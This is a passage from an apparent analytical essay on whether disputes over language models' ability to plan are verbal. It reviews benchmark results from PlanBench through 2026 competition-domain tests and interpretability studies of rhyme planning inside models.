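The outline has the same problem. Once a model has written its headings, they are part of its input, so a later section may match its heading because the model copied from the text. There is also no planning task, because nobody has specified which essays would reach the goal. And the model might have written the outline without considering any others. Many people would say that this model planned its essay, yet it doesn't definitely count as planning in any of the four senses. Those senses cover only what researchers in this debate look for, and people call other things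 planning too.

A typical classical planner searches through possible states, exploring the ones it rates as most promising first. When it finds a goal state, it traces the path back to the start, so the step that reaches the goal determines which earlier steps it prints. This makes classical planners the easy case. A skeptic and an optimist who discussed only these planners would never discover that they meant different things by "planning."

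### Which senses imply which

Competence implies success in the outcome sense on a good share of the tasks in question. The lookup table shows that success on one task doesn't imply competence.

A model can be competent without planning in the process sense, as the unstacking model shows for Blocksworld. But reliable competence on large tasks does rule out looking up each plan in a table. The largest Blocksworld tasks in the benchmark that Corrêa and colleagues used had 477 blocks, which can be arranged in a single tower in more than $10^{1000}$ ways, too many for any table to hold a plan for each. Anything that handles such tasks reliably must use a procedure far more compact than a list of answers, although the procedure needn't involve comparing alternatives.

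Nor does the process sense imply success. A driver can compare three routes carefully and choose one that crosses a bridge that closed yesterday.

The latent sense is independent of the other three. The model that writes "an accountant" has no planning task and need not have considered any other profession. Conversely, a robot could repeatedly compare where each possible next step would leave it and take the best one. If a course of action can be one step long, the robot would be comparing alternatives without representing any later step.

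### One concept or several?

Skeptics and optimists might share one concept of planning and differ only about what counts as good evidence of it. If so, the first premise of the argument that their dispute is merely verbal is false. Two doctors can similarly disagree about whether a patient has an infection, because one relies on a thermometer and the other on a blood test, while meaning the same thing by "infection".

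The way skeptics use benchmark scores supports this objection. Kambhampati and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the drop on obfuscated tasks "further suggests" that models are retrieving plans rather than doing "actual planning". If they had meant only that models returned few valid plans, the scores would have settled the matter. Optimists also treat scores as evidence of something else when they write that performance "signals" reasoning.

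But a shared concept is not enough for the objection to succeed. Kambhampati's phrase "as normally understood" implies that he uses "planning" as everyone does, and optimists could say the same. Chalmers's deferential squirrel case shows that people who defer to the same usage can still have a verbal dispute if they disagree about what that usage requires. So the two sides would also have to agree about what planning requires and disagree only about whether models meet that requirement.

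Huang and colleagues identified two abilities from models' benchmark scores. "Operational reasoning" covers whether an action is applicable and what it changes, while "structural enumeration" covers which states are reachable and what every plan has to pass through. This finding doesn't refute the objection, because it is about models rather than what researchers mean. People can share a concept of physical fitness even though strength and endurance vary separately. The finding matters more to anyone who has to choose $C$ and $r$, since a model could pass on one ability and fail on the other.

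A better test is what each person would retract after learning how the models work. Kambhampati comes close to answering this. He accepted that more fine-tuning might improve models' plans, but said that this would only turn planning into retrieval and "doesn't prove that LLMs are able to plan". In their paper on intermediate tokens, Kambhampati and colleagues similarly describe the training of reasoning models as "compiling the signal from the verifier into the model parameters". Better scores alone would not change his mind, so he can't be using the outcome sense of "plan".

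Sébastien Bubeck seems to have the same target, at least some of the time. He would presumably have to withdraw his claim that OpenAI's model reasons like a human if it turned out to be stitching together remembered text. But he also told Quanta Magazine that it is more productive to talk about what models can do than about why they can do it, which suggests he wouldn't mind much. Still, he and Kambhampati make incompatible claims about how the models work, so the objection largely succeeds for this pair, though they were discussing reasoning rather than planning.

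Corrêa and colleagues' criterion is harder to identify. They worried that Gemini 3.1 Pro had recognized some obfuscated domains from its training, which would be odd if only valid plans mattered. Yet they described its unstack-and-rebuild strategy without suggesting that it counted against the model. They apparently want to exclude recalled answers, as Kambhampati does, but seem willing to include a reliable procedure that compares nothing. Their criterion is probably closest to competence. The premise is partly true of this pair, and the difference in criteria matters mainly for models that have learned reliable procedures.

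The premise is plainly true of Kambhampati and the researchers who study latent planning. Hanna and Ameisen cite his group's 2024 paper in a footnote as an example of work on "explicit, verbalized planning", and treat their own subject as different. Kambhampati could accept every result in their paper and still deny that the model had worked out how to reach a goal, though a reader who saw only the titles might think they had found something he said did not exist.

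## What models have been shown to do, and whether both sides accept it

The second premise of the argument is that skeptics and optimists agree about the observed behavior of language models. They have little reason to dispute a recorded score, such as a validator accepting 206 of GPT-4's 600 plans. But people in this debate usually want to make more general claims about behavior, such as that models fail on long tasks or that they can handle unfamiliar domains. Two people can accept every recorded score and still disagree about these claims.

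The best-known skeptical results are about models from 2023 and 2024, and the figures have changed enormously since then.

### GPT-4 and the renamed blocks

PlanBench's main test set has 600 Blocksworld tasks with three to five blocks that take 2 to 16 actions to solve. In a 2023 study, Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4 these tasks and 200 from Logistics, a domain in which trucks carry packages within cities and airplanes carry them between cities. GPT-4 solved about a third of the Blocksworld tasks and at most 14% of the Logistics tasks. Its average across the domains was about 12%. The researchers also gave 50 people one Blocksworld task each, and 39 found a valid plan.

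The most influential part of the study was its use of obfuscation. One version, called Mystery Blocksworld, replaces the usual names with misleading English words, so that picking up a block becomes "attack", unstacking becomes "feast" and having an empty hand becomes "harmony". Another version uses random strings. The planning researcher Drew McDermott had introduced this kind of renaming at the 1998 planning competition to check that the competing programs didn't depend on knowing a particular domain.

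Without a worked example in the prompt, GPT-4 solved 210 of the 600 ordinary tasks, 1 of the tasks with misleading words and none of the tasks with random strings. A worked example raised the last two figures only to 26 and 12. In a later test, the same group told GPT-4 what each misleading word stood for, and it still solved only about 10%. This is surprising if the names were the only obstacle, since GPT-4 was good at translation and could solve about a third of the ordinary tasks.

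Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that GPT-4's successes probably came from pattern matching, because reasoning should still work when the names change. That conclusion is more open to dispute than the scores, because they tested people only on the version with ordinary names. People might also do worse if they had to "feast" one object from another, so the study doesn't show how large a drop in scores would be compatible with reasoning.

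### What the early optimists were claiming

In 2023, the two sides disagreed about models' behavior. Valmeekam and colleagues were responding to a growing number of claims, some based on anecdotes, that models had acquired abilities like reasoning and planning. Many of the examples involved kitchen chores, menus or weddings, and the prompts didn't list the available actions, so nobody could run a validator on the plans. Valmeekam and colleagues argued that most of the reported successes depended on a very forgiving standard of correctness, or on tasks whose steps could hardly interfere with each other.

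Some of this was a difference in criteria. Someone can call a sensible outline for a wedding a plan without expecting it to pass a validator. But anyone who inferred from the outline that the model could write executable plans was wrong about what the model would do, and defining "planning" would not have corrected the mistake.

To check how much the study's strict standard mattered, the researchers regraded GPT-4's Blocksworld plans, ignoring all preconditions and any fact that an action makes false. About 39% of the plans still failed to reach the goal. So a lenient grader would have given GPT-4 a much better score but would not have found it reliable.

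People can also mistake a bad plan for a good one. When the researchers showed GPT-4's suggestions to 48 people solving Blocksworld tasks, three accepted an incorrect suggestion and two of them submitted it as their answer. Most participants did not make this mistake, but the tasks were small and had exact rules.

### The test of o1

OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and within about a week Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati had run it on PlanBench. They reported the results in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), where "LRM" stands for "large reasoning model". The table compares o1-preview with GPT-4, and neither model was given a worked example. In the third row, the two studies used different random strings and prompt formats.

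| Blocksworld test | GPT-4 | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| 600 tasks, ordinary names | 35% | 98% |
| 600 tasks, misleading words | under 1% | 53% |
| 600 tasks, random strings | 0% | 37% |
| 110 larger tasks, ordinary names | not reported | 24% |

The larger tasks had 6 to 20 blocks and needed at least 20 actions. Most of the ones o1-preview solved needed fewer than 28 actions.

The skeptics immediately accepted that o1 was an improvement. They had regarded earlier models as approximate retrievers, but wrote that o1 seemed to have been "trained to be an approximate reasoner". They denied that its gains were general or robust, and noted that a hundred tasks cost $42.12 with o1-preview, compared with $1.80 with GPT-4. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all 600 tasks in every version, taking about a quarter of a second per task on a personal computer. *Planning in Strawberry Fields*,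 a longer evaluation by the same group (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024), also found significant improvements, but at a steep cost and without any guarantee of correctness.

Valmeekam and colleagues did dispute one claim about o1's behavior. Citing a post by OpenAI's Noam Brown, they say o1 was launched with the claim that it could now accurately identify unsolvable problems. They tested this by adding an impossible condition to the goals of 100 tasks, such as requiring block C to be on block D and block D to be on block C. In the ordinary version, o1-preview recognized 27 as unsolvable, gave a full plan for 54, and gave a dot or an empty plan for the other 19. In the version with random strings, it recognized only 16% and wrongly declared 11.5% of the solvable tasks impossible.

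Here the two sides disagreed about what o1 does when a task has no solution. Both could have stated the disagreement without the word "plan", and the way to settle it was to run the test.

### Gemini 3.1 Pro against the competition winners

Corrêa and colleagues tested newer models on much harder tasks than PlanBench's. They took eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition and generated 45 new tasks in each, using the competition's settings for size. Because the tasks were new, the models could not have seen the solutions in training, although they could have seen the domains.

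Each prompt contained the PDDL files for the task, examples from two other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. The models worked without tools. The table shows how many of the 45 tasks in each domain were solved by Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5 and Scorpion Maidu, the best of the classical planners. Obfuscating the tasks with random strings makes no difference to Scorpion Maidu.

| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini, obfuscated | GPT-5 | GPT-5, obfuscated | Did Gemini recognize the obfuscated domain? |
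|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 | Yes |
| Floortile | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 | Yes |
| Sokoban | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 | Yes |
| Transport | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 | Yes |
| Childsnack | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 | No |
| Miconic | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 | No |
| Rovers | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 | No |
| Spanner | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 | No |
| Total (of 360) | 234 | 245 | 231 | 205 | 152 | |

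Gemini's lead of 11 tasks depends on the choice of domains. It did especially well in Childsnack, which involves making sandwiches for children with allergies, and Spanner, which involves collecting spanners and tightening nuts. Corrêa and colleagues note that models excel in domains like these, where the same pattern of actions repeats. Without Childsnack, Scorpion Maidu would have led by 211 to 201. In Rovers, where several vehicles have to collect samples and send back data, Gemini solved about half as many tasks as Scorpion Maidu. Even so, the finding that Gemini performs at a similar level to the competition winners is robust.

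The optimists' own experiment supports what the skeptics had reported about earlier models. GPT-3.5 solved no tasks, and GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, solved 20 ordinary tasks and no obfuscated ones.

Obfuscation still reduced the number of tasks the newer models solved, but by very different amounts. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 14 fewer tasks, a drop of about 6%. GPT-5 solved 53 fewer, a drop of about 26%, and DeepSeek-R1 fell from 157 to 93, a drop of about 41%.

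Gemini's reasoning tokens show that it consistently identified four of the disguised domains from their structure alone, for instance by inferring that a grid with objects to push must be Sokoban. For those domains, it may have benefited from similar tasks in its training data. It never identified the other four.

Gemini's score fell from 141 to 134 tasks in the domains it didn't recognize and from 104 to 97 in the ones it did, a net loss of seven in each group. If its scores depended on recognition, we would expect it to lose far more tasks in the unrecognized domains. This is decent evidence that its success doesn't depend on naming the domain, but it isn't conclusive, because the two groups of domains differ in other ways and a model might draw on familiar material without writing down what it is.

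The models also wrote very long valid plans. Several had more than 200 actions, and one that GPT-5 wrote for the elevator domain Miconic had 1,729. But Corrêa and colleagues say that classical planners still have a decisive advantage at finding a shortest plan.

They also do not dispute the skeptics' complaint about inefficiency. The classical planners ran on a single processor core and typically solved tasks within seconds. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics-processor memory to run, and the language models used orders of magnitude more energy than the planners. Gemini also wrote many more reasoning tokens when the names were obfuscated, so its small drop in score understates how much harder the tasks had become for it.

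### Corridors of increasing length

*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, January 2026) seems to support the opposite conclusion. It uses a minimal version of Sokoban in which each puzzle is a straight corridor with the player at one end, the goal at the other and one box in between. The player solves it by moving in the same direction the right number of times. The researchers varied the corridor's length from 5 to 100 and presented each one in four orientations.

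They found that performance deteriorated when a solution required more than about 25 moves, and suggested that this reflects "a fundamental constraint on forward planning capacity". A constraint common to all language models is hard to reconcile with valid plans of several hundred actions, or with the valid plan of 1,729 actions that GPT-5 produced.

Much of the conflict probably comes from the choice of models and the set-up. Monti and colleagues tested DeepSeek R1, gpt-oss-120B and GPT-5-mini (their methods description names GPT-5, but the results are for GPT-5-mini). They limited the GPT models to 32,768 tokens per answer, which the models often reached on long corridors after repeating themselves. They scored an answer as correct only if it exactly matched the one shortest solution.

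The corridors may also test counting more than planning. Monti and colleagues think counting errors are the main reason for the failures. If a model loses count with probability $p$ at each step, its chance of getting through a corridor of length $\ell$ is roughly $(1-p)^\ell$. With $p = 0.02$, this is about 60% for a length of 25 and 13% for a length of 100. A small improvement in accuracy per step would therefore let a model manage much longer corridors, so it is risky to treat any particular length as a fundamental limit.

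Another of their experiments supports the counting explanation. They gave GPT-5-mini access to a classical planner, so it only had to describe the corridor in PDDL. This helped only modestly, because the model often described the corridor incorrectly and the planner then solved the wrong problem. Someone who saw only the first experiment might have blamed the model's planning for errors it made in reading the map.

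### Planning first and acting step by step

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues published more discouraging results in October 2026. They described 50 tasks in ordinary language, 40 of them solvable and 10 unsolvable, and kept a hidden PDDL version for checking the answers. Some systems worked offline, meaning they had to return a complete plan or declare the task unsolvable. Others worked online, as agents that took one action at a time and could query the current state. An online agent failed the task immediately if it tried an action whose preconditions didn't hold.

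The experiment covered four models, six prompting strategies and three agent architectures in 1,800 episodes. GPT-4o had the best offline result, solving 31 of the 40 solvable tasks (78%) with a prompt to think step by step. It also had the best online result, 16 of 40 (40%). All four models did worse online than offline.

In this benchmark, acting should be no harder than planning in advance. An agent can always ask for the full description of the task, work out a complete plan privately, and then carry it out one action at a time. Because the usual assumptions of classical planning hold, any plan that passes the offline check will also work online.

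The only thing that could get in the way is the limit on the number of calls an agent can make. Suppose that retrieving the description takes $c$ calls, the plan $\pi$ has $|\pi|$ actions, and the agent may make $K$ calls in total. It needs one more call to submit its answer, so the strategy works whenever

$$c + |\pi| + 1 \le K.$$

In the benchmark, $c$ is 4, and for solvable tasks $K$ is 20 or three times the length of the shortest plan, whichever is larger. If the shortest plan has 10 actions, the agent may make 30 calls but needs only 15. Every successful offline plan in the experiment would have fit within the limit.

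The online agents rarely did anything like this. They usually committed to one action at a time and rechecked the state before only 7.3% of their actions. Inapplicable actions caused 84% of their failures on solvable tasks.

The argument shows that a successful online agent could exist, but not that a given model will behave like one. GPT-4o could evidently find some plans offline that it failed to find or use while acting. A skeptic who watched it act and an optimist who asked it for complete plans would reach different conclusions about what it can do, even if both meant the same thing by "planning".

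A reasoning model showed a similar pattern in an earlier study. Schepanowski and Ling (2025), in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, tested four models on 50 random 8-puzzles, in which the player slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three grid. GPT-5-Thinking solved 30% of the puzzles when it wrote out whole solutions with the most helpful prompt. When they instead gave the models a list of legal moves and asked for the best one, updating the board after each answer, no model solved any. The models made only legal moves, but they returned to earlier positions or got no closer to the goal.

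The October 2026 study also found that models rarely recognize unsolvable tasks, doing so in 32 of 360 episodes (8.9%). They declared a solvable task impossible only once in 1,440 episodes. This looks more like a strong tendency to answer with a plan than an inability to tell solvable from unsolvable tasks, but the experiment wasn't designed to separate these explanations.

### Which gaps may come from weaker models

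Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. They sensibly chose models without built-in reasoning, because they wanted to know whether prompting strategies and agent architectures help, and those methods were designed for such models. The results are therefore weak evidence about the best models available in October 2026, and the researchers acknowledge that reasoning models may behave differently.

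The same caution applies to *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, October 2026), which replaced a growing share of the names in 40 Blocksworld tasks with meaningless ones. The number of valid plans fell from 27 to 16. The experiment isolates the effect of names well, but the model was Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model without built-in reasoning, and its answers were limited to 2,048 tokens. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost a much smaller share of its successes on far larger tasks.

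Debnath and colleagues also begin by stating that language models "remain unreliable" at planning, and cite the 2023 PlanBench paper as evidence. A reader could easily take the statement to be about the models of 2026. Some of the apparent disagreement about behavior may arise because one person is talking about current models and another is repeating results for models that few people still use.

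Percentages from different studies also don't reliably show which model is better. GPT-4o scored 78% in the October study, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 68% (245 of 360) in the competition domains, but the tasks were very different. The shortest plans for the October tasks have 2 to 63 actions, while some of the competition tasks need many hundreds. On those tasks, GPT-4.1 scored under 6%.

### Results from late 2026

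Corrêa and colleagues' figures are from May 2026, and later models may score higher. Nobody seems to have published a comparable PDDL test of Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the strongest public models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as of December 2026. There are results for some closely related models on other kinds of task.

Cheng and Ling (2026), in *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles*, tested seven models on four-by-four sliding puzzles, some with blocked squares. Each model had to write out the whole solution in one response without tools. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's Astra (version unspecified) each succeeded in all 1,200 attempts, including on puzzles whose shortest solutions have 60 moves. The other four models, which were smaller or older, solved between 56% and 84% of the main set, which went up to 40 moves.

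The prompt asked for a shortest solution, and the best models did much worse at finding one than at finding a valid solution. Astra found a shortest solution in 27% of its attempts on the main set, Fable 5 in 24% and Opus 5.5 in 10%. On the puzzles that needed 50 or 60 moves, Astra's solutions were about 71 moves too long on average. An optimist would probably have predicted the perfect validity, and a skeptic the mediocre efficiency.

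Ling is an author of both puzzle studies, which appeared 11 months apart. In the earlier one, the best model solved 30% of puzzles on a smaller board, and the study concluded that current models had substantial limitations in planning. The two results aren't exactly comparable, because each puzzle in the later study has a shortest solution in which every move brings a tile closer to its place, whereas random puzzles can require moving a tile away and bringing it back. Even so, going from 30% on small boards to 100% on larger ones is a big change, and a general claim based on the earlier results would have been out of date within a year.

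The newest models still often fail when they have to work from pictures. In *MindTopo*, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models on 1,500 visual puzzles in which the model rotates pipes, untangles ropes or traps a moving cat, and sees a new picture after each action. GPT-6 Astra solved 49.8% of them and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19.8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had outscored the competition winners on PDDL tasks, solved 4.2%.

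All 13 models that Ge and colleagues tested scored lower on these puzzles than on questions about similar pictures. But random choices also did worse on the puzzles, succeeding 0.5% of the time against 7.9% for the questions, so the lower scores don't show that planning is the models' particular weakness. As with the corridors, a model may fail because it has misread the scene. The difference between Gemini's two scores does show, however, how much its success depends on the form in which it receives a task.

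### What is agreed, disputed and unmeasured

The second premise is mostly true of recorded scores. Skeptics themselves measured the jump from GPT-4 to o1, and optimists confirmed that earlier models could barely solve anything. Both sides accept that obfuscation lowers scores, that models are far more expensive than classical planners, and that a model's plan is not guaranteed to be valid. The skeptics' papers all predate the May 2026 figures, but Kambhampati's more recent remark that the newest models are accurate suggests that skeptics accept those figures too.

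Both sides also expect models to be useful when combined with other programs. In *LeanPlan* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol wrote heuristics, which are estimates that guide a search. A program using them solved 281 of 900 competition tasks, compared with 221 for a leading planner that also guarantees shortest plans. Kambhampati's group could welcome this result without changing its view of what a model does alone.

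Broader claims about behavior remain in dispute. Monti and colleagues think that the decline on long tasks may come from limits of the models' architecture that more reasoning tokens won't overcome. Corrêa and colleagues see a steep upward trend and say that the open question is how far it will go. These views imply different predictions about the next models, and clarifying the meaning of "planning" would not resolve that difference. The premise that both sides agree about the models' behavior is therefore false when one side holds the first view and the other holds the second.

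Several relevant tests are missing. The low rates of recognizing unsolvable tasks come from o1-preview and from models without built-in reasoning. Corrêa and colleagues counted only valid plans, so their scores don't show whether Gemini 3.1 Pro would recognize such tasks more often. Nobody has repeated the comparison between offline planning and online action with the strongest reasoning models. The total number of valid plans also doesn't show a model's component skills, which are tested separately in ACPBench-Hard, the benchmark Huang and colleagues used. The obfuscated tasks still have no human score, although people have been drawing conclusions about reasoning from them since 2023.

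## What researchers mean by planning inside a model

Benchmarks measure only what a model writes. Some researchers instead look for planning in a model's activations, and several have reported finding it. They mostly study rhymes and short phrases, in models much weaker than the ones that do well on planning tasks. They also define planning differently, and the same model can meet one definition but not another.

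### Reading a later word from the activations

On the weakest definition, a model is planning a word if someone can predict the word from the model's activations before the model writes it. Researchers usually do this with a probe, a small program they train to guess something from the activations at a single token. If the probe also guesses well on texts it wasn't trained on, the activations contain information about the coming word.

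In *Where's the Plan?*, Nicole Ma and Nick Rui trained probes to predict later tokens from the activations of models in the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. On ordinary text, the probes got worse the further ahead they predicted, and at eight tokens they did no better than a method that just predicts common words. The probes did far better on rhyming couplets. The model received the first line of a couplet and wrote the second, and a probe tried to predict the second line's rhyming word from the activations at the line break, on average eight tokens before that word.

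Model size also mattered. In the Gemma-3 family, a probe at the line break beat a probe one token later by 11 percentage points in the model with 1 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and by 38 points in the model with 27 billion.

On the weakest definition, then, the largest model in each family plans its rhymes. Ma and Rui call such information only "planning-compatible", because a model might copy the sound of the first line's last word to the line break and never use the copy.

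### Work that pays off only later

Under a second definition, a model plans if it does work at one token that is useless for predicting the next token but helps with later ones. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) calls this pre-caching. The paper's alternative explanation is "breadcrumbs", where the information that best predicts the next token also happens to be useful later. A probe can't distinguish the two, because either would leave information about later words in the activations.

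Ordinary training encourages pre-caching. Let $\ell_j$ be the model's expected loss at position $j$, which measures how badly it predicts the token that follows, and let $\theta_i$ be the model's parameters as it uses them at position $i$. Training adjusts the parameters using the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_{i} \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j .$$

The terms with $j = i$ reward computation at position $i$ that helps predict the next token, and those with $j > i$ reward computation there that helps with later predictions. Wu and colleagues trained models without the second group of terms, a method they call myopic training, and measured how much worse the resulting models were.

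They first built an artificial task in which a model sometimes had to output a sum of sines computed from the previous ten inputs. Computing the sine of the current input doesn't help with the current answer, but it makes later answers much easier. In one version of the task, the ordinary model had a loss of 0.003. The myopic model had a loss of 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 it would have had by always answering zero. Using probes, they confirmed that the ordinary model was computing each sine early.

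Pre-caching mattered much less for natural language. A small GPT-2 model had a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A model that couldn't use earlier tokens at all had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of using them. Wu and colleagues concluded that breadcrumbs explain most of what small models do, but found that pre-caching became more important as models grew to 2.8 billion parameters.

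In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) tested whether pre-caching explains why probes can read later words. In Gemma 2 2B, information that mattered mainly for later tokens contributed less to predicting those tokens in advance than information that mattered mainly for the next token. A model can therefore do well when planning is defined as pre-caching but not when it is defined by what probes can read, or the reverse.

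Pre-caching also differs from the latent sense of planning. In "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", a representation of "accountant" can count as latent planning, but it isn't pre-caching because it helps the model choose the next token, "an". In the artificial task, computing the sine early is pre-caching, but the model uses the sine in a later answer, and it doesn't shape any of the outputs in between.

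### Features, circuits and interventions

The stricter definitions require evidence that the model uses the information. Researchers test this by changing the information and seeing what happens to the output.

To study a plan inside a model, researchers first have to find it in the model's activations. A single number in the activations usually responds to many unrelated things, so they train a second network to describe the activations with a much longer list of numbers, most of which are zero at any moment. Each entry in the list is called a feature, and researchers label it by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. For example, a feature that responds to texts about accountants becomes the "accountant" feature.

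A circuit is a map of how features influence one another and the output. It only approximates the model, so researchers treat it as a hypothesis and test it by intervening on the model itself. They can ablate a feature by setting it to zero, or steer the model by strengthening a feature, reversing it or adding one from another text. They can also patch the model by replacing some of its activations with those from a different prompt.

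### The carrot and the rabbit

The best-known result of this kind comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected improvisation, with the model choosing a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line that led to "habit". Steering toward the unrelated word "green" at the line break produced a line that led to "green", but the same intervention at other tokens had no effect.

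The features also affected the words in between. The "rabbit" features promoted other features that are active before comparisons, which helped produce the word "like". When the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for instance, injecting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

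This is strong evidence about some couplets in one model. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tools may have missed such features in the other poems, or the model may not always choose its rhyme in advance.

### Gemma's code and Gemma's couplet

Nainani and colleagues wanted a definition that would work for any model and task. Their first criterion, future-token encoding, is that a feature active now must promote a particular later token, which means that token must rank near the top when the feature is converted directly into scores for every token in the vocabulary. The second, precursor influence, is their suppression test. Removing the feature must remove the later token and change the text leading up to it.

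Nainani and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B the same line about the carrot. It produced "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and no feature met both criteria. Features promoting "habit" had an effect only at the last moment, so they classified the line as improvised. The two models' lines rhyme about equally well, and a reader could not tell from them which model had chosen its rhyme in advance.

But the same small model met the criteria on some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second elements, which in Python means writing the index 1 near the end of the line. A feature promoting "1" was already active when the model was about to write an earlier comma. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, so "1" never appeared and the program failed its test.

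Of 60 programming tasks that the model could solve, the researchers classified 13 as planned and 11 as improvised, and couldn't classify the other 36. The base version of the model, which hasn't had the extra training to follow instructions, solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. Planning in this sense doesn't guarantee a good result, because the base model sometimes met the criteria for planning but prepared for the wrong token and got the answer wrong.

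### From "an accountant" to couplets in Qwen-3

Hanna and Ameisen's definition has two conditions, which they call forward planning (causing the later word) and backward planning (causing words that prepare for it). They tested for both in Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

Their simplest test had 458 descriptions of professions and objects, 105 of which called for "an". The two smallest models always used "a". Larger models did better on "an", and the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of those cases right. Ablating the features for the planned word made "an" less likely in cases a model had got right, and multiplying those features by five made "an" much more likely in cases it had got wrong. Neither intervention had much effect on "a", which is the more common article and seems to be the default.

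A second task makes it unlikely, at least in general, that the smaller models failed simply because they didn't know the word "accountant". The models read stories, such as one in which four of five dogs leave, and had to continue with "there is 1" or with "there are" and a larger number. Small models worked out the number correctly but still wrote "there are 1 dog". They had the information they needed to choose the verb but didn't use it in time.

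One could also object that "an accountant" is a single stored phrase, so producing it takes no preparation. Hanna and Ameisen reply that this is much less plausible for "is 1", where the larger models also succeeded. But the ability was inconsistent. On a similar task with the Spanish articles "el" and "la", they found few features for the planned words, and intervening on those features had little effect.

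The couplets gave a more negative result. The 14-billion-parameter model produced a proper rhyme for about 60% of first lines. When the researchers suppressed the features for the original rhyme and strengthened those for a different one, the model switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so there was forward planning. But it didn't change the rest of the line in a way that prepared for the new rhyme. While still steered toward that rhyme, the model was about as likely to produce it at the end of its original line as at the end of the altered one.

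The circuits suggest that this is because Qwen-3 mostly wrote the second line without regard to the rhyme. Near the end of the line, features that detect an approaching line ending caused it to retrieve the rhyming sound from the first line. Some circuits did contain features for a specific word that might prepare a short phrase, such as "in the night". But when the researchers used such features to steer ordinary prose, only about 10% of the largest model's outputs were coherent and contained the word, with the preceding text adapted to fit it.

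### One task, six verdicts

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) were much more positive about planning in rhymes. They concluded that implicit planning is a "universal mechanism" in models with at least 1 billion parameters. They tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen3 models. For each pair of rhymes, they calculated the average difference in activations between first lines with one rhyme and first lines with the other. They then added 1.5 times that difference to the activations at a single token near the end of the first line, which generally changed the rhyme and the words leading up to it.

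The table gives the verdict on rhyming under each test.

| Study | What the test requires | Which models plan their rhymes? |
|---|---|---|
| *Where's the Plan?*, weaker test | A probe can read the rhyme at the line break | The largest in each of three families |
| Maar and colleagues | Changing activations near the end of the first line changes the rhyme and the words before it | All those tested, from 1 billion parameters |
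| *Where's the Plan?*, stricter test | Replacing activations at the line break itself changes the rhyme | Only Gemma-3-27B |
| Nainani and colleagues | A feature promotes the later word, and suppressing it changes the text at once | Not Gemma-2-2B, on the carrot couplet |
| Hanna and Ameisen | A representation of the rhyme causes both the rhyme and a line that prepares for it | Not clearly any Qwen-3 model up to 14 billion parameters |
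| Lindsey and colleagues | Changing features for the planned word changes the ending and the words before it | Claude 3.5 Haiku, in about half of the poems |

Some of these differences are plainly about the word "plan". Ma and Rui found that patching activations at the first line's last word changed the rhyme in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, while patching the line break had almost no effect. They describe these models as conditioning on the last word throughout. Maar and colleagues count a very similar effect at the last word as a representation of the planned rhyme. Both descriptions fit a model that keeps a record of the last word, such as "fright", and uses it later to produce a rhyme. Whether that record is a plan for "night" depends on the definition of "plan".

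There also seems to be a factual disagreement about whether the second line prepares for its rhyme. Maar and colleagues took second lines that models had written, removed the first line and the final word, and had the models fill in the ending. All the models produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that the lines did lead up to it. Hanna and Ameisen found little sign of this when they compared steered and unsteered lines. The measures differ, so a weak effect could show up in only one of them. Running both on the same couplets would help resolve the disagreement without first defining "planning".

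### Why "Texas is Austin" doesn't count

Hanna and Ameisen do not consider a model to be planning just because a probe can read a later word from its activations. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a probe could perhaps read "Austin" from the activations at "Texas", but the model would write "is" whatever the capital was.

Hanna and Ameisen also tested whether models use the information that probes find. Dong and colleagues had trained probes to predict aspects of a model's future output from its activations at the end of the prompt, and treated success as evidence of planning. Hanna and Ameisen repeated one of these experiments, in which a model read the first sentence of a story and wrote a second sentence introducing an animal. Probes predicted the animal quite well in several models. They then replaced all the activations at the last token of the prompt with those from a prompt that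 had led to a different animal. The models switched to that animal less than 10% of the time, and usually kept the original.

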